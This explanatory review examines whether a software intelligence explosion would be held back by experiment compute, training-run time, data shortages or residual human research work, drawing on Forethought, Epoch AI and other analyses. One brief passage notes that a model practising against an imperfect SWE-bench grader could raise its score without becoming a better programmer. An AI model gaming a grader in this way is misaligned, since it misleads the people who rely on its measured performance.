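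He defines these compute-dependent methods as ones that help little or not at all in small models, and he counts the transformer among them. But Gundlach and colleagues found that even a very small transformer needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. A team with a handful of chips would have seen that the transformer was better, though not how much its advantage would grow with scale.

Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, fits his definition more closely. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so it looked unimportant. It became valuable as models grew. Even so, an engineer could have calculated the memory saving for a large model without training one, but would have had to test whether the model's answers got worse.

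Researchers can also detect an advantage that grows with scale by training models at several small sizes and extrapolating. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, according to Forethought. That forecast covered one training recipe, whereas research requires choosing between recipes. Gundlach and colleagues did compare recipes, and their final experiments ran for three days on eight old graphics chips. If their extrapolation is sound, small experiments can identify a method that works better at large scale. The 352-fold gain depends on the same assumption.

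Small tests have sometimes misled researchers. The Kaplan scaling laws were wrong partly because they were based on experiments with models that were too small. Tillman also cites a study of data filtering, the practice of removing low-quality text before training. Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute it was better to keep everything. This kind of error is worse than misjudging the size of a gain, because a company relying on small tests would have adopted a method that made its largest model worse.

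Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has driven much of the recent progress, may also be hard to test on small models. The model attempts a problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A small model may never solve a hard problem, which leaves nothing to reinforce. Tillman thinks it likely that this method depends strongly on scale, but he knows of no conclusive evidence. The experiments by Josephson and by Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured only how well models predict text.

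Extrapolation gets riskier the further it goes. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a discussion between Tillman and Tom Davidson, Tillman doubts an estimate of how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain. The estimate relies on the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. This strange result is a good reason not to use a formula for language models to estimate the ultimate limits of learning.

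### Have large tests become scarcer?

Davidson replies with the historical argument from Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, that algorithms have kept improving even as *near-frontier experiments* (tests close in size to the largest training runs) have become scarcer. According to the review by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of full-sized runs the world could carry out falls by about a quarter each year, or more than 20-fold in a decade.

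Josephson answers that small tests have become much larger. An experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small next to the training of GPT-4 but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. He thinks such mid-sized experiments give researchers enough information to spot methods that depend on scale. This explains well why progress continued, but it concedes much of Davidson's point, because if mid-sized tests are enough, a company does not need to run full-sized ones constantly.

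A bigger problem for Davidson's claim that progress hasn't slowed is that measured efficiency could have kept rising even while researchers made fewer important discoveries, because the transformer's advantage over older designs would have grown as compute grew. To support his argument, someone would have to show that researchers kept making important discoveries at the same rate.

Fixed hardware would at least stop the decline, as long as the largest runs did not take up a growing share of the chips.

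### What companies spend their compute on

Companies already spend far more on research than on final models. Epoch AI notes that the 90% estimate for OpenAI, given above, is based on media reports. Better evidence has since come from MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), two Chinese companies that have gone public. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found the same pattern at both. Cunningham and colleagues report similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

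Copying does not remove the need for this spending. MiniMax and Zhipu can learn from what the leading companies release, but Epoch AI points out that they still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so evidently they have a lot left to find out even when they know a method works for someone else.

We can't tell from these shares how large the experiments are. A company that uses nine times as much compute on experiments as on its final training run might do nine tests at full size, 900 at a hundredth of full size, or some mixture. Some of this compute doesn't go to testing ideas, because Denain and Wu include what companies use to generate training data and to train models they never release. A list of experiments by size, showing which ones changed the final model, would do more to settle the question than another estimate of the total. AI companies could compile such a list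 from their own records.

### The wait for each training run

Training takes time even when a company has enough chips. If each new generation of AI researchers needs a three-month training run, there can be at most four generations a year. Progress could still be very fast. Four generations would multiply effective compute 10,000-fold if each had ten times as much as the last, or 16-fold if each had only twice as much.

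A company can shorten the wait by using more chips at once. Suppose it trains a new model every three months on 10% of its research chips. It could train one every month on 30%, if the work divides efficiently among them. That would leave 70% of the chips for experiments instead of 90%, so the company would run about 22% fewer experiments.

It can also use better algorithms to finish sooner. Forethought's example is a two-month run followed by a 30-fold gain in efficiency. With the same chips, the company could use that gain in any of these ways:

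| Length of the next run | Effective compute, compared with the last model |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 30 times |
| 20 days | 10 times |
| 2 days | the same |

With shorter runs, each generation would therefore gain less capability, but the generations would arrive faster. Suppose efficiency triples between one model and the next, and the company uses part of the gain to make each run a third shorter than the last. The runs take 3, 2, 1.3 and 0.9 months, and so on, so even an endless series of them would fit into nine months. Each model has twice the effective compute of the one before, instead of three times. The fifth is ready before the end of the eighth month, with 16 times the effective compute of the first. A company that kept to three-month runs would finish its third model after nine months, with nine times the effective compute of the first.

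Shortening training runs reduces capability more if algorithms depend on scale. In Cunningham and colleagues' toy model, cutting a run to a third of its length on the same chips cuts training compute, $T$, to a third. If the company already has better algorithms than its compute lets it use, capability falls to a ninth, because the shorter run both provides less training and limits the company to worse algorithms.

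So far, companies have made their training runs longer. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expected runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that to make little economic sense. During an intelligence explosion, the incentive to finish early would be much stronger, since a model could be out of date before its training ended.

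Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion, not prevent it. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding, need no new training run. But the nine-month series works only if researchers keep tripling efficiency between models as the time available shrinks from months to days. They would also have to test each new method in that time. If a method shows its value only in a large model, they could not test it in a few days without taking many of the chips needed for the next training run.

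## Does a shortage of data hold AI back?

Better algorithms and more chips help only if a model has something worth learning from. Four kinds of data could run short:

- Text for *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of writing, mostly from the web.
- Practice tasks with checkable answers, such as a programming problem that comes with automatic tests. Models learn from these by reinforcement learning.
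- Records of skilled work, which show step by step how an experienced lawyer or chip engineer does the job.
- Facts that nobody has gathered yet, because the experiment or the ten-year project that would reveal them hasn't happened.

More thinking helps with some data shortages much more than others. An AI can write new practice problems in seconds, but it can't get the results of a drug trial until someone runs the trial.

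In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson examined possible data shortages and concluded that they would slow an explosion but not stop it. He is less confident about the stage before the explosion, and thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the initial automation of AI research.

### Running out of text

Each year, web text grows by about 3% while the compute companies use for pretraining grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). That gap can't keep widening for long if each new model needs more text than the last.

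Davidson replies that a software intelligence explosion doesn't need a growing supply of text. With a fixed number of chips, a company couldn't train on much more text even if more were available. Researchers can also reuse the same text in every experiment. This resolves the worry about quantity, but algorithmic efficiency might still depend on finding *better* text.

Companies can also learn more from the text they have. Kim and colleagues allowed themselves unlimited compute but only 200 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Repeating the text too often, or making the model too large, eventually made its predictions worse, because the model fitted its training text too closely. They prevented this by penalising large numbers inside the model up to 30 times more heavily than usual, and by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that their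 best recipe, extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models, needs about a fifth as much text as the standard one. In a more practical test, training this way on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text gave better results than ordinary training on 73 billion.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained on 100 million tokens and matched what a reference recipe would achieve with about 1.3 billion. But averaging eight ordinary models had already given a tenfold gain, so their new method added less than the roughly 13-fold total suggests. Rephrasing the training text with a model also helps, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that this gain adds to the one from averaging.

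These measurements are real, but leading models train on at least 50,000 times as much text. The methods also use extra compute to make up for having less text, so they are a poor choice for a company whose main shortage is chips. The best result in *q0* took 960 passes through the data.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Measured algorithmic progress includes gains from better data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of the recent gains.

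His main example compares two open models. Qwen3 has nearly the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes to training data full of mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Qwen3 also had more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. He also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data and each had revenue of around \$1 billion. His view is an informed judgement from someone who works in the field, but he says he offers no detailed evidence for it.

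Millidge proposed a better test, which is to train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a similar experiment. The team took one public model design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. That is 3.6 doublings of efficiency from data and 1.9 from design, so data supplied about two thirds of the doublings. This split is rough, because the two changes together reduced compute only about 15-fold, while multiplying their separate effects would give 44-fold.

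The result may not hold for large models, because filtering tends to help them less and some design improvements help them more. The experiment also did not include reinforcement learning.

If the result holds, it affects the returns to research, $r$. Suppose $r$ is 1.5 and two thirds of the doublings come from better data. If companies ran out of ways to improve their data, $r$ would fall to 0.5 and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. This could happen with web text, because most of the collections in the experiment were different selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much sorting can improve a fixed stock of text. But AI systems could do much of the sorting themselves, by training small models on different selections and keeping whichever worked best, so data might improve much faster before the improvements ran out.

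### Practice tasks and the human level

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data. Developers build a *training environment*, for example a copy of a shopping website, in which the model attempts tasks and a program checks whether it succeeded. According to Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, one engineer spends about a week on each to correct a single weakness in a leading model (cited in Reed 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*). Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, doubts that week-long fixes of this kind will produce a superintelligence.

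People who can build good training environments are scarce too. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes environments that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. He told the news site Transformer that few people in the world are good enough at such attacks to design the tasks, and that companies that rush will "just produce slop" (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*).

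AI can already make some of its own practice tasks. For example, it can invent mathematics problems and keep the answers that pass a check. Because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, AI can set tasks harder than any it could solve. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. The evidence that AI-made practice works is strong in games, mathematics and programming.

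It is much weaker where the check only roughly measures success. According to Reed, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a programming test. A model that practised against such a grader could improve its score without becoming a better programmer.

Davidson expects data to become harder to improve once AI is better than the best people. Until then, companies can draw on human experts, as OpenAI reportedly did when it paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models. After that, AI would have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and training the next model to reach the same answer quickly.

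He also describes a "paradigm tax". AI has learned today's methods from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs people have written. If it invented a successor to the transformer, no such material would exist, so the AI might be worse at using its own invention than at using the old design. It could write the missing tutorials, but that would take time and compute.

Davidson says that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose an explosion would take four months to reach somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half, so progress still accelerates.

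The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that data problems slow every step by the same factor. If better data took more and more thinking to produce, the first step might take 1.5 times as long and the second six times as long. Both would then take six months, so progress would no longer accelerate. If the number of chips were fixed, the extra thinking would also leave less compute for experiments. Some indirect evidence supports Davidson, since companies' data has been approaching expert level in many areas and progress there may not have slowed. But his estimate that data problems would probably make an explosion less than twice as long is a guess.

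### The chip factory

Most work leaves no record that a model could learn from. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work, and the web holds billions of lines of it. Reed argues that for most other jobs, the web has commentary and advice but no account of the steps.

In the Transformer article, Reed uses the chip manufacturer TSMC as an example. Even if every employee wore a camera, explained each action aloud and answered the AI's questions, he expects that developers would need months of recordings before they could start, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such delays would stretch takeoff by several years, though this is his own estimate and isn't based on an experiment. McIntyre's experience gives Reed's view some support, since he finds raw recordings of experts at work too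 unstructured for today's training methods.

Davidson's answer is to record many people at once. If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras, four months would yield over 300 years of experience per job. That could work well for jobs that repeat the same tasks every day. But four months of recordings can't capture the whole of a longer project, however many people wear cameras. An engineer who chooses a new manufacturing process, for example, may not find out for years whether it was the right choice, and the recordings would end before then.

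At that point the missing data is a fact about the world that nobody knows yet. Reed argues that learning more from each example can't help when there are no examples. Simulation doesn't help either if the AI has to guess how the real process behaves. He makes the same argument about markets, where nobody knows what customers want until they have the chance to buy it.

The owners of useful data may also refuse to share it. TSMC's knowledge is the source of its profits, and a rival could use an AI that had learned it. Davidson suggests that an AI company could offer more than the owner would ever earn alone, or train a model that only the owner may use. But he shows how bargaining could fail. Suppose three companies earn \$1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns \$9. If only two sell, it earns \$5, and the one that held out takes \$4 of that because nobody can do without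 it. Each company would rather hold out for \$4 than sell for \$3, an equal share of the \$9, so the deal may collapse. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is, and he expects competition to break most such deadlocks. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of a software explosion.

### How much practice does a learner need?

That forecast depends on *sample efficiency*, which is how much a learner gets from each example. Davidson expects AI researchers to develop an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. A new worker at TSMC, for example, doesn't need millions of recordings to learn the job.

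Today's models learn from data far less efficiently than people do. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. That is at least 50,000 times as many.

Larger models learn more from each token, but not by nearly enough. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a model's prediction error is

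$$\text{error} = e + \frac{p}{N^{a}} + \frac{q}{D^{b}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $e$ is the error that no training removes. The constants $p$ and $q$ set the scale, and the exponents are about $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. An infinitely large model would have no middle term. Compared with a model that balances size and data in the best way, it could reach the same error with less text by a factor of

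$$\left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten. If the formula holds, closing the gap takes a different way of learning.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent about sixteen years watching things move. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers disguised the ladders, enemies and other objects in a simple video game. The time people needed to finish it rose from less than two minutes to more than twenty. The essay also describes EfficientZero V2, an AI system that learns an internal model of a game and practises inside it. After about two hours of play per game, its average score on a set of Atari games was above the human level, though it still did badly in some games where rewards are rare. As with the savings on text,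 this approach takes more compute for each hour of real experience.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, replied that nobody has a general algorithm that could train for 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Patel similarly argues that models need examples from hundreds of experts to learn each skill after pretraining, whereas an experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to pick up a new programming language. Prior knowledge therefore explains only part of the gap.

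Humans show that efficient learning is possible. How soon AI researchers would achieve it is conjecture, and Davidson concedes that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. He also sees a second route, which is for models to learn on the job. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, with no further training, so models can already learn quickly when they have a good background. Learning from months of work at a factory is a bigger step. Davidson thinks it would require models that keep what they learn as internal "thoughts" instead of words. He is confident that this will work, but this is a forecast.

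His best evidence is that learning algorithms transfer between fields even when trained models do not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. The transformer was designed for text and is now also used for images, sound and robot control. Reed objects that AI researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without real problems to try it on. Davidson proposes that they develop algorithms on mathematics and programming, then test them on very different digital tasks, such as computer games, accounting software and old government IT systems. This would be a good test for office work but a weaker one for factory work, where mistakes are too expensive for the AI to learn by making a million of them.

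### Fast in the data centre, slow outside it

Both sides could be right about different parts of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow capability*, which helps AI improve algorithms, from *broad capability*, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so software progress accelerates under the same condition as before, $\varepsilon > 1$, regardless of broad capability.

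Broad capability accelerates only if

$$\varepsilon + s > 1$$

Here $s$ describes what happens to the benefit that broad capability gets from better algorithms. If that benefit stays constant, $s$ is zero and broad capability accelerates too. If data from the outside world runs short, the benefit shrinks and $s$ is negative. For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 2 and $s$ be −1:

| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Time it takes | Rise in broad capability | Rise per month |
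|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 40% | about 3% |
| Second | 6 months | 20% | about 3% |
| Third | 3 months | 10% | about 3% |

Algorithms improve faster and faster, while broad capability grows at a steady pace.

Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress would be fastest in work where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as programming, mathematics and much of AI research. An AI could invent many training methods and test them on existing chips before a factory finished one trial of a new process. It might become far better than any person at software while still having little skill at making chips.

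That wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips, but advances would come suddenly in software and mathematics and more slowly in manufacturing and medicine. The missing factory data would matter much more if software progress stalled and further acceleration depended on making more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks might also discover a learning algorithm that needs little data and keeps learning while in use, which would quickly make the system more broadly capable. But Reed told Transformer that AI research includes skills that people learn only from long experience, such as judging which ideas deserve an expensive test. If algorithms can't improve without those skills, a shortage of data would lower $\varepsilon$ itself and could stop the explosion.

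### A test that would separate the two sides

Davidson and Reed disagree about how much data a new model needs to master an unfamiliar job. Researchers could measure this by picking a job whose software, records and customs have never been shared outside one company, and giving the model what a new employee gets, such as manuals, a few weeks of watching a colleague and corrections from a supervisor. They would then count the examples and days the model needed to match an experienced worker, and repeat the test with each new generation of models.

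If the number of expert examples a model needs to learn a job fell from thousands to a few dozen, Davidson's main reply would have the evidence it now lacks. If every job still took hundreds of experts and its own training environments, Reed's account would look more plausible, even if the same models set records on every benchmark. Developers must not know the test jobs in advance, or they could train for them. The model should also do badly before it practises, or the test would measure what it already knew. Some of the jobs should involve projects that last a year or more, since testing only work with quick feedback would favour Davidson's view.

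AI companies' accounts offer a rougher measure, which is the cost of expert data for each new skill they teach their models. The companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, but that total may keep rising simply because they are teaching models more skills. A steep fall in the cost per skill would suggest that models were learning to learn.

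## What if people are still needed for part of the research?

AI may learn to do most of AI research well before it can do all of it. People would do the rest, such as choosing which ideas are worth an expensive test, and the AI's work might have to wait for them.

Computer designers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes people ten months, and AI learns to do 90% of the work instantly. People still need a month for the remaining 10%, so research goes at most ten times faster. If AI does 99% of the work, people need about three days, and research goes at most 100 times faster. More generally, if people do a share $h$ of the work at their old pace and AI does the rest $s$ times as fast as they did, the speed-up is

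$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If people still do 10% of the research ($h$ = 10%), AI that does the rest ten times as fast as people speeds up research as a whole 5.3 times, and AI that does it a thousand times as fast speeds it up 9.9 times.

Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of the work cannot replace one another, which is too strict for some research. If a person usually picks the one idea in ten that is worth testing, a company with enough chips could have AI test all ten instead. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law allows the share and the productivity to vary but always assumes the most severe bottleneck.

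The law also assumes a fixed split of work between AI and people. If AI goes from doing 90% of the work to doing 99%, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 100 times. Research could therefore keep accelerating with people still involved, as long as their share of the work shrank quickly enough.

### A model with a shrinking human share

Models of research usually measure all researchers in the same unit, so enough weak researchers always equal one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the usual models were right, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so in his model extra copies of an AI help only with tasks that the AI is able to do at all.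 The model has five parts:

1. AI research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them and AI can do some. The share that only people can do is $h$.
2. A fixed stock of chips runs the AI researchers. *Efficiency* is how much research they produce per unit of inference compute, so a rise in efficiency is like a bigger AI workforce.
3. The company puts its people, whose number is also fixed, on the tasks that AI can't do. AI does the rest.
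4. The tasks combine into research output. Plenty of one task partly makes up for a shortage of another, with an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ between 0 and 1.
5. Research improves AI technology, which raises efficiency and shrinks $h$. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find.

With an unlimited AI workforce, research output would reach $h^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$ times what the people could produce alone. If $\sigma$ is 0, this is $1/h$, which is Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value for $\sigma$ is 0.61, which puts the ceiling much higher. His formula gives these multiples of what people could produce alone:

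| Size of the AI workforce | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 AI researchers per person | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 per person | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 per person | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |
| Unlimited, by Amdahl's law | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Greater efficiency is not enough on its own if people are still needed for part of the research. If AI can do only half of the tasks, going from 100 to 10,000 AI researchers per person raises output only from 5.5 to 5.9. The AI researchers finish their half almost at once, so the pace then depends on how quickly people finish theirs. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. The part of the work that isn't getting more productive comes to make up most of the total cost.

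Greater capability alone isn't enough either. If a company has ten AI researchers per person, it makes no difference whether AI can do 90% of the tasks or 99%, because the same chips have to cover the extra tasks. The company still has only 11 researchers, ten AI and one human, for each person it started with.

### The two conditions

Neither kind of improvement has to stop for an acceleration to fail. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, it is enough for one of them to be too slow. Let $A$ be the level of AI technology. When $A$ rises by 1%, efficiency rises by $\eta$% and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by $\mu$%. As in Charles Jones's model of research, $\lambda$ measures how much extra research at one time speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. An explosion requires both

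$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

The efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the returns to research, $r$, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns, $r_C$, are the number of times the human ceiling on output doubles when cumulative research doubles.

In the long run, the smaller of $r_E$ and $r_C$ determines whether progress speeds up. If $r_E$ is below 1, progress slows however many tasks AI can do. If $r_E$ is 2 but $r_C$ is 0.8, the AI workforce grows quickly enough, but the tasks that only people can do hold progress back more and more.

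In this model $h$ keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so an explosion does not require full automation. If AI learned to do every task, the human ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain.

### What recent progress implies

To estimate $r_E$, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at the leading laboratories. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

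The share of research that AI can do is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives an $r_C$ of 3.45.

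He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values:

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns, $r_C$ | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns, $r_E$ | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both (an explosion) | | | 49% |

A software intelligence explosion (SIE) occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That share depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is "not the probability of an SIE". He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

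The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The other five inputs together account for 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth had one. Published estimates of this rate differ widely. One, based on the falling price of running open models, is 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, is about 9% a year.

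The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Tadepalli counts only staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also count compute for experiments and assume that research effort has tripled each year. Dividing by their figure instead lowers $r_E$ to about 0.84, below the threshold.

The capability estimate assumes that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it, which makes the estimate less safe than it looks. Deciding whether to abandon a line of research might take an experienced person an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. If the work left to people consists of short decisions like this, AI won't automate it just by reaching a longer time horizon, and 3.45 is too high.

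The model also leaves out any limit on experimental or training compute. A shortage of either could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. But the model treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as a gain in efficiency, so it may fail to predict an explosion that such judgement could cause.

### Losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language models, expects the human part of the research to keep limiting progress. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development and might soon be able to replace most remote workers. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because each round of AI improving AI loses some of its gains to friction.

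One source of friction is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model that predicts text better isn't always more useful. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the last stages of training comes from gaining the final 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

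Lambert thinks the most important friction comes from running many agents at once. A researcher with three or four agents gets a lot more done. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also so similar that they tend to propose the same solutions. He concludes that the final bottleneck will be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time experiments take. He adds that people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips, but he expects this to slow progress only slightly.

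But a feedback loop can lose a lot of research to friction and still accelerate. Suppose that without friction, each generation of AI would make progress 50% faster than the last. If friction always wastes a fifth of the research, it slows every generation by the same proportion, so each still makes progress 50% faster than the one before. Friction would stop the acceleration only if it wasted a growing share of the research.

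Lambert thinks the bottlenecks grow as companies add agents. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives this view some support. Estimates of the returns to research come from periods when the number of researchers grew fairly slowly. If AI researchers multiply very quickly, the difficulty of dividing the work among them may matter much more than those estimates suggest.

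The argument that supervision is a bottleneck is less convincing, because the limit is on how much people can supervise. An AI able to plan research could assign the 300 tasks itself. Lambert replies that AI will soon run into the same problem, and whether he is right depends on how well AI can choose what is worth doing. AutoML is also a weak precedent, since it searched among options that people had defined, while today's agents can read papers, rewrite code and propose new designs.

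### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how AI could make real discoveries on its own without replacing researchers. The paper compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent is like a cheap robot that quickly picks all the apples it can reach, but only people can pick the higher ones.

Let $q$ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, $x_P$ and $x_A$ the amounts spent on people and on agents, and $k_P$ and $k_A$ how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of money. The share of apples left on the tree is

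$$q\,e^{-k_P x_P - k_A x_A} + (1-q)\,e^{-k_P x_P}$$

Only the low apples, in the first term, respond to spending on agents. Suppose agents can reach half of the apples and find them ten times as cheaply as people do. Measuring spending in millions of dollars, let $k_A$ be 1 and $k_P$ be 0.1. The share of apples picked is then:

| Budget | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 million | 32% | 10% | 32% |
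| \$5 million | 50% | 39% | 58% |
| \$10 million | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| \$20 million | 50% | 86% | 91% |

In this model, each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress, after which progress returns to the pace that people can manage. In the usual models of AI-assisted research, better AI speeds up progress permanently. In early 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that the jump on a typical problem was equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work. Running the same agent again doesn't double the gain, because the agent has already made the improvements it can find. The best plan is then to spend the first \$2.2 million on agents and everything after that on people.

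Much of their evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Over 77 records, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. People made one of the deepest contributions by inventing a new optimiser, Muon, which cut training time by 21%. Several companies later used it in very large models. Two improvements from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. One replaced slow code with faster library calls, and the other combined two steps of a calculation to reduce memory traffic. In a similar project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself, but said they weren't groundbreaking research.

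In a follow-up, METR (2026) proposed comparing agents by their *expenditure horizon*, the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI. In the table, this horizon is about \$7 million. On the speedrun, METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly \$2,500 in human labour, so agents are more cost-effective only if they achieve the same improvement for less.

One reply to the sceptical reading of the model is that, in AI research, the apples help to build the next robot. Suppose a new generation reaches 10 cm higher than the last, and the apples it finds there let the next one reach another 12 cm, and the one after that 14.4 cm. The gains keep growing without any help from people. If each gain were only 80% of the one before, starting from the same 10 cm, the robots would never get more than 50 cm higher in total. Self-improvement sustains itself if the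 number of apples per centimetre, multiplied by the centimetres that each apple adds to the next robot's reach, is above 1, but nobody has measured either number.

Cunningham and Shetty leave out two things that could change the result in opposite directions. A human discovery can open up improvements that AI agents are able to find, much as the transformer gave researchers many small variations to try. But some ideas need a large experiment before anyone knows whether they work. For this reason, Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do worse in pretraining than in work where small tests are enough, such as improving prompts.

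### Is AI acquiring research taste?

Researchers call the judgement of what to try *research taste*. It includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. If AI lacks it, people may remain the bottleneck even when agents write all the code.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can design good experiments once someone else has chosen the problem. It used eight new problems in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent did all the programming so that coding skill would not affect the score. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

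The main measure is how much compute a model needs to match the expert. A model that reaches the expert's score in 20 chip-hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2, the same gain as doubling the chip's speed. Better taste could therefore ease the shortage of compute for experiments.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. GPT-4's multiplier in 2023 was 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

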